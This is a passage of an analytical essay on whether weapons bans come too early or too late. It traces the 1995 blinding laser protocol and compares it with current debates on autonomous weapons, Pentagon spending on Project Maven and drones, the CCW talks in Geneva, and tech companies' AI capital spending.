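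Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of experts on blinding laser weapons, covering the technology, the injuries and the law. One meeting examined battlefield injuries because opponents of a ban argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. At the last meeting a large majority of the participants favoured a treaty, but most governments remained indifferent to a danger that nobody had demonstrated.

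Supporters of a ban on laser weapons got their opportunity from the campaign against landmines. In 1993 France requested a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. The conference was meant to strengthen the rules on landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure kept the agenda open to anything else. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States had declared its opposition.

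By 1995 blinding laser weapons were close to being sold. That spring the Chinese company Norinco promoted a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its main uses. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cited estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing, and reports of programmes in seven other countries. The US sent two types of laser weapon to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them.

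The American position then changed within weeks:

- **31 August 1995:** The Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for fifty of the rifle lasers, part of a $275 million programme to buy about 2,500.
- **1 September:** Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and backed negotiations on a ban.
- **5 October:** The Pentagon cancelled the rifle laser while delegates in Vienna were finishing the text.
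- **13 October:** The conference adopted the protocol.

Perry was under pressure from Congress, where 51 members had written to him in July, and from Human Rights Watch, which had published details of ten American programmes in May.

When the protocol took effect in July 1998, the ICRC described it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed in battle, according to a statement in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). The claim that the ban came before any use needs some qualification. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reported that the ICRC regarded an American soldier in the Gulf War as an early victim. He lost his sight after seeing a flash from an Iraqi bunker through a rangefinder. American military intelligence also thought it highly probable that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war. Ordinary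 military lasers can cause such injuries too, so these reports do not establish that anyone had used a purpose-built blinding weapon.

The ban on blinding laser weapons, the usual model for acting early, came before wide use but about twenty years after the first dedicated investment. The late spending even helped the campaign. According to Doswald-Beck, ministries had been indifferent because they thought such weapons were far in the future, if they were possible at all. The Chinese and American products changed that, and also showed that the weapons would spread quickly. The proposal had failed in 1986, when the weapons seemed imaginary, but it succeeded in 1995, after a sales leaflet for one of them had appeared. This fits the "viability window" in the 2019 post on the ICRC's blog.

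The protocol was also narrower than its reputation suggests. It prohibits using blinding lasers and transferring them to others, but it is not a capability ban, because states may still make them. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but governments left that out because four objected that it would require verification, which the conference had no time to negotiate.

The protocol's wording closely followed American policy, and Human Rights Watch suspected the Pentagon of drafting that policy to protect its existing programmes. The protocol covers lasers designed to blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. But a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person using them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argued that the protocol could not excuse deliberate blinding of this kind. Less than three weeks after the conference, a US Army lawyer suggested that governments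 had meant to outlaw only mass blinding, but Perry later rejected that interpretation.

### The cases side by side

The table shows how far each weapon had got when governments agreed on a rule.

| Rule | Existed? | Dedicated investment? | Used in war? | Relied on? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Yes | Some | Not widely | No | Largely unchallenged, but colonial wars exempt |
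| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in colonial wars | To some extent, by Britain | Britain accepted it in 1907 |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Yes | Very little | Not widely | No | Expired after five years |
| Renewal of the balloon ban, 1907 | Yes | Growing | Not widely | No | Several major powers stayed out, and bombing from aeroplanes began in 1911 |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Yes, for about 20 years | Not confirmed | No | No known use in war by 2015 |

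None of these bans came before the weapon existed in some form. The 1899 balloon ban covered the weapon with the least investment behind it, yet it lasted five years. The bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers came after dedicated investment and held up better. How much militaries relied on a weapon fits the outcomes more closely than how much had been invested in it, though not perfectly, since Britain gave up a bullet that its colonial troops were using.

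### Campaigning without victims

One disadvantage of seeking a ban early is that campaigners often win support through public outrage at a weapon's effects, and an unused weapon has no victims. Governments that want the weapon can then dismiss the harm as speculation. At The Hague in 1899, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan opposed a ban on gas shells on the ground that nobody had developed them, so nobody could yet prove them inhumane.

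Campaigners against a new weapon can draw on public horror at an earlier one. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure entitled *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918 ... Lasers 1990s?*, with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover. Supporters of a ban on blinding lasers also pointed out that many countries still executed criminals but none blinded them as a punishment. The comparison worked because people who were unfamiliar with the weapon were still familiar with the injury. It is harder to make such a comparison for a danger that resembles nothing in people's experience.

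Outrage is not always enough to get a weapon banned. The bombing of Guernica in 1937 horrified people in many countries, but governments that expected to fight for survival did not give up bombing cities. Renic and Percy conclude that the success of efforts to ban a weapon depends as much on how receptive the audience is as on the weapon itself.

Some critics think shock produces bad law. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* argues that weapons bans reflect the science and emotions of a particular moment and cannot adjust when technology improves. The law lets armies use a laser to burn an enemy to death, but not one designed to blind him, even though medicine may one day restore his sight. Human Rights Watch had already responded to part of this argument in 1995, saying that an army that blinded its enemies would probably go on to shoot them, so the lasers would make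 killing easier rather than replace it. The general point still has force, since a ban written before anyone has used a weapon depends on a forecast, and governments seldom repeal a ban when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

### Usefulness or timing

The gains armed forces expected from a weapon explain these cases better than the date of the ban does. The balloon ban is the most informative case because the proposed rule stayed much the same between 1899 and 1907 while expectations changed. Countries that had pulled ahead in aeronautics turned against the ban, but Britain, which felt threatened, came to support it. Growing investment alone would not explain why they moved in opposite directions.

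Blinding lasers are a similar case. The United States had spent heavily on them but had little to lose from a ban. Human Rights Watch concluded from talking to engineers and officers in the American programmes that the weapons had very little military use. Smoke and dust weakened the beam, the operator could not easily tell whether it had hit anyone, and long-range guided weapons did much of the same job better. Defense Secretary William Perry found little enthusiasm for the lasers among senior officers, and one of his officials said they met "no ascertainable military requirements".

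Watts reaches a similar conclusion from a much longer list that runs from poison and crossbows to nuclear weapons. He identifies six traits that affect whether states will tolerate regulation of a weapon:

- **Effectiveness:** whether it reaches enemies that other weapons cannot, or could win a war.
- **Novelty:** whether it resembles weapons that soldiers already know.
- **Deployment:** how far armed forces have bought it and built it into their operations.
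- **Medical compatibility:** whether military doctors can treat the wounds.
- **Disruptiveness:** whether it threatens the existing military or social order.
- **Notoriety:** how strongly the public disapproves of it.

He thinks effectiveness may matter most. He calls the link between a weapon being undeployed and states being willing to regulate it "tenuous", partly because governments have also restricted landmines and cluster munitions after deploying them in large numbers.

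Timing and usefulness are hard to separate, however, because armed forces spend most on the weapons they expect to be useful. If bans on heavily funded weapons usually fail, the obstacle may be the weapons' expected usefulness rather than the spending. Lasers are valuable evidence because they had already received investment but had proved disappointing, which makes them a real example of the disappointing weapon in the previous section's table.

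Uncertainty about a weapon's usefulness does not necessarily help a ban, either. In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his traits to these weapons and judged a specific and widely ratified ban unlikely in the near term, most of all because it was uncertain how effective they would be. A government that cannot tell whether a weapon will matter may prefer to keep its options open, as the balloon delegates did by giving their ban an expiry date.

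The best argument that timing matters is that weapons become harder to restrict once they are in normal use. Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), compares the protocols to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The protocols on blinding lasers and on fragments that X-rays cannot detect set clear limits early and influenced what armed forces developed. Rules on landmines, which armies had already built into their plans, took longer and have proved easier to reverse. Nunn concludes that governments should act before battlefield practice sets the standard. Her comparison supports acting before armed forces rely on a weapon, but it does not isolate the effect of timing, because they also valued landmines more than blinding lasers or undetectable fragments.

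Early action may therefore help most where a weapon's value comes from being part of a larger system. Nobody had written tactics or trained units around the rifle laser, so the Pentagon could cancel it in a day. If the Army had bought all 2,500 and given up other equipment to make room for them, the same modest weapon would have been harder to abandon.

### Lasers as a precedent for AI

In November 2015, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic presented the laser ban as a model for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* lists five concerns raised in both debates: offence to humanity and public conscience, danger to civilians, the risk of proliferation, doubts about what existing law covers, and the need to protect legitimate technology.

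The risk of proliferation can give an advanced military power a reason to agree to a ban. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting estimated that developed countries would have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Once mass-produced, the weapons would cost about as much as an ordinary rifle, and terrorists and criminals could get them. According to Human Rights Watch, this prospect helped persuade armed forces that they were better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did.

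Crootof replied later that month that lasers are a poor precedent. Armies that gave up blinding lasers could still use lasers to aim, dazzle an enemy temporarily, and keep lasers that sometimes blinded people by accident. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can work where humans would die or react too slowly, and no substitute does the same job. She thinks they have more in common with crossbows and submarines, which governments tried and failed to ban. But she also thinks states may regulate weapons they will not prohibit, as they have with nuclear weapons.

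*Precedent for Preemption* had partly anticipated this objection. It concedes that blinding lasers were one type of weapon and would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class and might. It argues that this makes a ban more urgent, because the harm could be greater and could include an arms race. This explains why a ban would be desirable, but not why governments would accept one. If a weapon could transform warfare, governments have more to fear from rivals having it, but also more to gain from having it themselves. Crootof criticizes Human Rights Watch for counting the greater harm without considering how the greater military value would affect governments' willingness to agree to a ban.

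Human Rights Watch's argument about legitimate technology is more convincing. By 1995 lasers read bar codes, played compact discs, measured distances and guided bombs, so a great deal of general investment had gone into them. That investment did not block the ban, because the protocol left those uses alone. Japan, Italy and the European Union supported a ban on the understanding that it would not restrict legitimate uses, and the United States insisted on the same condition. This is direct evidence that money spent on a general technology is not always an obstacle to banning one application of it.

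Peters notes that modified rangefinders and target designators can become weapons, so governments could not have eliminated the ability to blind people without giving up much of their other equipment. Instead, they banned weapons designed to blind. That ban is a good precedent for banning a particular use of AI, but a much weaker one for banning an ability that comes with a useful general model, because developers may not have designed the model for the forbidden purpose.

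### What a handful of cases can prove

Three cases cannot settle whether early bans work better than late ones, and Renic and Percy do not claim otherwise. All three began as attempts to regulate early, so they allow no proper comparison with late attempts. Renic's wider project, which he presented in a seminar at Oxford University, is better suited to the question. It covers six cases and distinguishes rules made before a weapon's first use, during its early use, and after long and widespread use.

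Even six cases would leave many explanations open. The bans involved different weapons, wars, diplomats and decades, and any of these differences could explain the outcomes. The laser protocol also depended on luck, because a conference had been called to discuss landmines, the Swedish government was determined, and two products appeared at the right moment. Watts says of his longer list that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than anything about the weapon. There is also no list of early bans that nobody proposed, or that diplomats dropped before outsiders noticed.

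The claim that failed rules have value is particularly hard to test, because a rule that leads to a better one 78 years later counts as a foundation, and one that has not done so yet still might. Testing it would also require looking for early efforts that made later ones harder. The effort to ban blinding lasers may be an example, because its early failures gave opponents a precedent. After Sweden's proposals failed again in 1988, an American legal memorandum, which the ICRC reproduces in its casebook, cited the failures as a sign that a ban lacked international support. The damage did not last, since governments agreed to a ban seven years later.

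## What armed forces have paid for

In 1995 the Pentagon could drop its rifle-mounted laser within weeks because the whole programme was worth about $275 million and no unit depended on it. American forces have been buying AI for almost ten years. In 2026 the Pentagon requested roughly two hundred times as much, not adjusted for inflation, for a single drone office. But some of the largest sums have only been requested, and much of the money would buy things that nobody proposes to ban.

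The Pentagon requests defence money, Congress appropriates it, and officials then obligate it by signing contracts. Although a request is evidence of what defence leaders want, the factories, jobs and units that would lose from a ban come only with signed contracts.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against working on military AI. The project continued with Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data. Palantir joined shortly after Google left and has been the main contractor ever since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS.

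Its best-known product, the Maven Smart System, combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and a person checks the label. The software then ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel needed. The operator orders the attack and watches the result on the same screen. The Pentagon's AI chief said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

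In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. CSIS reports that on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as was possible before it. Even if these figures overstate the software's effect, results like these make armed forces unwilling to give up a system.

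The money came slowly and then all at once, as the figures in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* show:

| Period | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year contract with Palantir | Up to $480 million |
| May 2025 | Higher ceiling on the contract, through 2029 | Nearly $1.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2025 | Planned spending on the command software programme that includes Maven | Over $103 million |
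| Fiscal 2026 | Planned spending on the same programme | Over $240 million |
| Fiscal 2027 | Request for the same programme | Over $2 billion, with over $1.5 billion of it for wider access to Maven |

The $1.3 billion is a contract ceiling, the most that the Pentagon may order, not the amount it has spent. The Pentagon plans to request more than $1.9 billion a year for the programme from 2028 to 2031.

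On 9 March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the budget. Feinberg wrote in a memo that this would give Maven stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every American regional command already used it. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS's estimate for a year later is about 80,000, extrapolated from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

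Maven has therefore crossed all four thresholds: it exists, the Pentagon has paid for it specifically, commanders have used it in war, and they now rely on it. But it is not an autonomous weapon as campaigners define one, because a person still orders each strike.

### Replicator and DAWG

The drone programmes have a shorter and less successful history. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, promised to field thousands of cheap drones within two years to counter China. She called the programme Replicator, though it has nothing to do with AI systems copying themselves. Hicks later put the cost at $1 billion, split evenly between fiscal 2024 and 2025.

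Outsiders had trouble finding Replicator's funding in the Pentagon's budget. *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (Robertson, 2024) reports that the budget slides gave the programme no funding line of its own, and that the comptroller said the 2025 share was in a classified part of the budget. A Navy budget official told reporters that the Navy's request included Replicator money, but the Navy then corrected this, saying he had confused it with funds for other projects. The Pentagon said the reason for the secrecy was that it did not want China to know what it was doing.

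In January 2025, seven months before Replicator's deadline, senior Pentagon officials said that the programme was on schedule. Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, reported that many people working on it outside the Pentagon thought it was too small to matter without more money and more weapons on order. That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the programme had fallen short of its target and that the work was moving to another office, DAWG.

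DAWG, which tests and evaluates autonomous systems with special operations forces, had $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

The figure that most strongly supports the claim that the window has closed is a funding request. In October 2026, two weeks into the fiscal year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking Congress for roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, also reports a $53.6 billion request for an initiative called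 Drone Dominance, but cautions that the budget documents do not show whether this is the same money. These figures probably overlap a good deal, so adding them up would be a mistake.

By August, three of the four congressional committees that review the defence budget had marked up the request, according to McDougall (2026), *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects that the Pentagon moved many core priorities out of the annual budget and into one-time funds. The committee argues that manufacturers need steady orders before they will invest in new production. It also notes that almost a year after Congress passed the last package of one-time funds, officials had obligated only half the money.

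The senators supported buying drones but disagreed with the Pentagon about how to pay for them. They recommended adding almost $92 billion to the annual request, for needs that included drones and defences against them. The method of payment affects how hard a ban would be. Hegseth described his $50 billion as a one-time investment. Such spending leaves a stockpile but may leave fewer factories and workers waiting for the next order. Annual funding, which the senators prefer, would create more lasting opposition to a ban.

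### A command with its own careers

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that he had already ordered a single manager for unmanned systems in July. The new command would go further, with powers like those of a military service and responsibility for both buying weapons and using them, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Hegseth also announced new occupational specialities in each military department, so that people can make a career of autonomous warfare.

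The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for its first operations. It needs authorisation from Congress, but the two officials in charge wrote that the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

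The command may matter more to the prospects of a ban than any year's budget. Congress can refuse to fund next year's drones, and drones wear out or become obsolete. A command has a commander who testifies before Congress, officers whose promotion depends on its importance, and a staff that writes plans around its weapons. The rifle laser had none of these in 1995. In the condition for accepting a ban, the command mostly raises C, the political cost of stopping, and would do so even if the drones turned out to be mediocre.

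### Intelligentized warfare

The Chinese armed forces use the term "intelligentized" warfare for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. Their doctrine places it after "informationized" warfare, in which networks and shared data connect the forces. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. Xi Jinping's report to the 2022 Communist Party congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Both documents set a direction for the armed forces, but neither contains a budget for AI.

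*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that Chinese military units and state-owned arms companies had awarded in 2020. Its rough estimate was that the Chinese armed forces were spending in the low billions of dollars a year on AI. The estimate is now old, and the researchers could see only published contracts, so it reveals little about secret programmes.

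*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) reports that China and Russia both named 2028 to 2030 as the period when they would begin automating their forces on a large scale. China has chosen its Wing Loong drones for upgrades that reduce the need for a remote pilot. It has also drawn major universities into weapons work under a policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes military spending even harder to measure. If a university laboratory develops navigation software for both delivery robots and attack drones, there is no obvious way to decide how much of its budget is military.

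Any figure for Chinese spending on military AI could therefore be far too high or far too low, so it is a poor basis for claiming that China has invested too much to accept a ban. China's published doctrine is better evidence of whether it would accept one. The doctrine shows that the leadership expects AI to be valuable in war, and a weapon's expected value explained whether earlier bans succeeded or failed better than the money spent on it.

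### What the money buys

The American spending falls into three groups, which differ in how close they come to anything that campaigners want to prohibit.

| What the money buys | Main example | Scale | Who chooses the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and defences against drones | DAWG | $54.6 billion requested for 2027 | A person or the machine, depending on the model and its settings |
| Targeting and command software | Maven | Contract ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion; over $2 billion requested for 2027 | A person, with suggestions from the software |
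| Access to general models | Anthropic's Claude on classified networks | A $200 million contract | A person, with help from the model |

Most of the money is in the top row, but not every drone is an autonomous weapon, since a soldier may steer it by radio all the way to its target. According to Oliverio, the $53.6 billion Drone Dominance request consists of $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", and $4.3 billion for institutions and staff. Only the collaborative autonomy money, about 8% of the total, is labelled as paying for autonomy. The true share must be higher, though the budget does not show by how much, because some of the drones and defences will have autonomous functions built in.

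Cheap drones also make autonomy easy to add later. In December 2025 the Army announced that $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. Hegseth expects the armed forces to handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions in later years. Finding a skilled pilot for each would be hard, and an enemy can make a piloted drone useless by jamming its radio link. Both problems give an army a reason to let the drone finish the attack by itself, and the change may need only new software. Money for drones is thus a kind of general investment that makes autonomous weapons cheaper and more likely, even though it isn't spent on autonomy.

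### General models inside military software

Access to general models costs the armed forces little because companies had already built them for other customers. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir in November 2024. Claude then supplied the language abilities in the Maven Smart System. It lets analysts question the system in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. In a recent book about Maven, an unnamed official credited such models with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed.

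In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of Claude. When the company kept its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models on classified networks.

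The Pentagon refused to let a supplier set the limit on autonomous weapons, which does not prove that it would reject every limit. "Any lawful use" would not cover fully autonomous lethal weapons if a treaty or an act of Congress made them unlawful. Much the same happened with Google in 2018, though this time more companies were ready to step in. Refusals by individual suppliers are unlikely to stop a capability that the armed forces want, which is an argument for a public rule.

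It also shows where reliance has developed. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that replacing Claude takes a great deal of work because the new model has to be connected to classified systems. He never wants to depend on a single supplier again. The armed forces would strongly resist a rule that withdrew the models already in use. They would lose future improvements under a rule against training more powerful models, but it would not interrupt current operations.

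None of the programmes described here has self-replication or superintelligence as its stated purpose. The least clear case is Project Meridian, which Hegseth announced with the new command. Its co-directors, Elon Musk, the drone maker Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, are to identify the technologies that American forces must master next. That brief is broad enough that it could lead to a programme for more advanced AI. Published budgets also cannot rule out a secret one, since even Replicator's drones were partly in the classified budget.

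### Which bans the spending obstructs

Scharre and Lamberth suggested a ban on all small armed drones, which would be easier to verify than a ban on autonomy alone. Few campaigners propose it, but it may be the ban that this spending damages most. The United States is now ordering such drones by the hundred thousand, and Russia and Ukraine fight with them every day. Investment has pushed negotiators towards a ban on autonomy alone. Armies could keep their drones under that ban, but compliance would be so much harder to check that negotiators could not enforce it.

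What armies expect to need obstructs a ban on all autonomous weapons more than the money they have already spent. If jamming were rare and pilots plentiful, armies could obey the ban and still use nearly everything they have bought. But in a war with heavy jamming, their drones would lose much of their value under the ban. Armies with larger fleets would therefore lose more, even if they spent nothing further on autonomy.

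The narrower prohibitions that the ICRC wants, on weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, would rule out less of this spending. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming drones targets machines, so most of the $14.4 billion for defences against drones could probably go ahead. So could weapons that hunt for radars or tanks, if they behave predictably and meet the ICRC's proposed limits. Armed forces would mainly lose small drones that find and kill soldiers without a pilot. That would be serious for an army short of infantry, but these drones account for much less of the budget than the headline figure.

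A rule that a person must properly review each target would mostly affect Maven. If each of the 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran had needed ten minutes of one analyst's time, the review would have taken about 167 hours, or seven analysts on duty around the clock. A force that has replaced a cell of 2,000 people with one of 20 could staff that. Ensuring that the review is real would be harder. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that "human in the loop" is coming to mean someone who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

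Military spending is a far smaller obstacle to bans on self-replication or superintelligence. No command, career or factory in these programmes depends on either capability. Armed forces could still oppose such bans if they feared losing access to better general models, but the money at stake is mostly commercial.

### Too late for a full ban?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the time for discussing full bans on autonomous weapons "seems increasingly in the past". They thought it would have been best if nobody had developed the weapons, and they worried mainly that wars would become more frequent once an aggressor no longer had to risk many of its own soldiers. But the major powers had already committed to making these weapons a core part of their forces, so the researchers concluded that it was more useful to argue over how armies develop and share them.

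Existing weapons support part of the claim that the window has closed. It is too late to ban weapons that find and attack their own targets before they exist or before anyone has paid for them. At least 24 types of loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, were available in 16 countries. Israel's Harpy has long been able to find and destroy radars whose positions were unknown at launch. Turkey's Kargu-2, which can recognise and attack individual people, was on the battlefield in Libya, and at least 14 other models had specifications suggesting a similar ability.

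It is less clear whether a ban could still come before armed forces rely on these weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that governments and manufacturers are vague about whether soldiers have used the autonomous modes in combat. Activists at the UN talks in November 2026 said that armies had used drones able to strike independently in some instances but had not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners have some reason to stress both the danger and the time left to act, so their estimate is not obviously slanted.

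The 2024 paper also treated announcements as commitments. One of its main American examples was Replicator, which it expected to change warfare drastically within a few years, but the program fell short. Since then the Pentagon has asked for more than fifty times Replicator's budget and started to build a command, so the paper's forecast now looks stronger than its evidence did at the time. But the argument applies only to a full ban. The paper itself calls for international standards on how much autonomy is acceptable and for armies to keep a significant human presence on the battlefield, both of which would limit weapons that armed forces have already bought.

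### The decision in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which they added the laser protocol in 1995. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

The experts made some progress on substance. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for a two-tier approach, in which governments would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with the laws of war and limit all others. Most states also accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" for what a lawful attack requires. The United States regarded such control as useful guidance, while Austria,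 Pakistan and the ICRC argued that existing law already implied it.

Definitions caused more trouble. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the talks to cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons, but most states feared that this word would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count a weapon as autonomous only if it identifies, selects and engages targets, partly to keep guided missiles outside the rules. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identifies" could make the rules too narrow. Bruun and colleagues trace these disputes to the states' interest in which weapons a future agreement would leave out. The article in Communications of the ACM had predicted this kind of bargaining.

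Israel and the United States, among the states with the most to protect, also moved somewhat. They gave initial support to an ICRC proposal to keep "lethal" and add a sentence making clear that weapons with non-lethal effects are not excluded. The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, its chair told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report significantly watered down but reported that a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules.

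In November the treaty's members met to decide what to do next. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on rules to keep machines from killing without human control. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Russian objections over procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. After 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the delegates agreed to develop rules within two years but did not decide whether they would be binding.

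The chair called the result a significant achievement, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate watered down. Both descriptions are fair. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so either the United States or Russia could have blocked the decision alone, but neither did. Despite their heavy investment, neither has refused to discuss limits. But they give up very little by agreeing to talk, and the same consensus rule will let either reject the text in 2028.

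Some of their reasons are unrelated to money, and a government with no autonomous weapons could share them. In 2023 the State Department said it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding agreement, because states still disagreed about basic matters. According to Breaking Defense (2023), American officials feared that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving applications in the countries that obeyed it. Russia and the United States have both argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient.

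However, the State Department called negotiations premature in March 2023, and the Pentagon announced Replicator only five months later, in August. A year after that, Simmons-Edler and colleagues considered a full ban nearly out of reach. If a government says it is too soon to negotiate until it starts buying, there is never a right time to negotiate, and the "viability window" hoped for in a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog can pass unnoticed.

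Supporters of binding rules could turn to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus and has adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. Governments could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In 2025 most states still preferred the Geneva talks. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would be quicker and probably stricter, but the countries buying the most drones could stay out, as several of the leading air powers did when the balloon ban came up for renewal in 1907.

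Staying in Geneva also has a drawback. The talks there are due to produce a text by late 2028. By then, the Autonomous Warfare Command will have been operating for about a year if the Pentagon keeps to its schedule.

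## What companies have paid for

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, put more than $210 billion into capital spending (buildings and equipment) between July and September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. That is about four times the $54.6 billion that the Pentagon requested for its drone office for a whole year. Most of the companies' spending goes on data centres and the chips inside them. If investment has closed the window for bans on self-replication or superintelligence, this spending is mainly responsible.

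### Several different trillions

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, added up the capital spending of the same four companies and Oracle, mostly from their official filings. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. In the table below, the 2025 figures and the 2027 estimates are theirs. The 2026 figures are the companies' October guidance as Fitzgerald reports it, except Oracle's, which comes from Wachter and Wachter's earlier forecast.

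| Capital spending, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 132 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 65 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 72 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 381 | 785–805 | 1,090 |

The totals are approximate because Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years end in June and May, and because some of the spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

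No company had published a spending figure for 2027 when Wachter and Wachter made their estimate in June. They inferred the estimate from what the companies had disclosed about future business, such as Amazon's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic for seven gigawatts of computing capacity. In October the companies still had not given investors a figure. Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expected its spending to "increase significantly".

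People who say that companies are investing trillions in AI may have any of several sums in mind:

| Sum | Whose money | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.09 trillion | Five companies | 2027 | Estimated capital spending |
| $1.08 trillion | Alphabet alone | From October 2026 to beyond 2031 | Promised purchases, leases that have not begun and other obligations |
| Just over $4 trillion | Six companies | As of November 2026 | Existing debt, leases, promised purchases and guarantees |
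| $10.3 trillion | Everyone building in the United States | 2025 to 2032 | Projected investment in chips, buildings and power supply |

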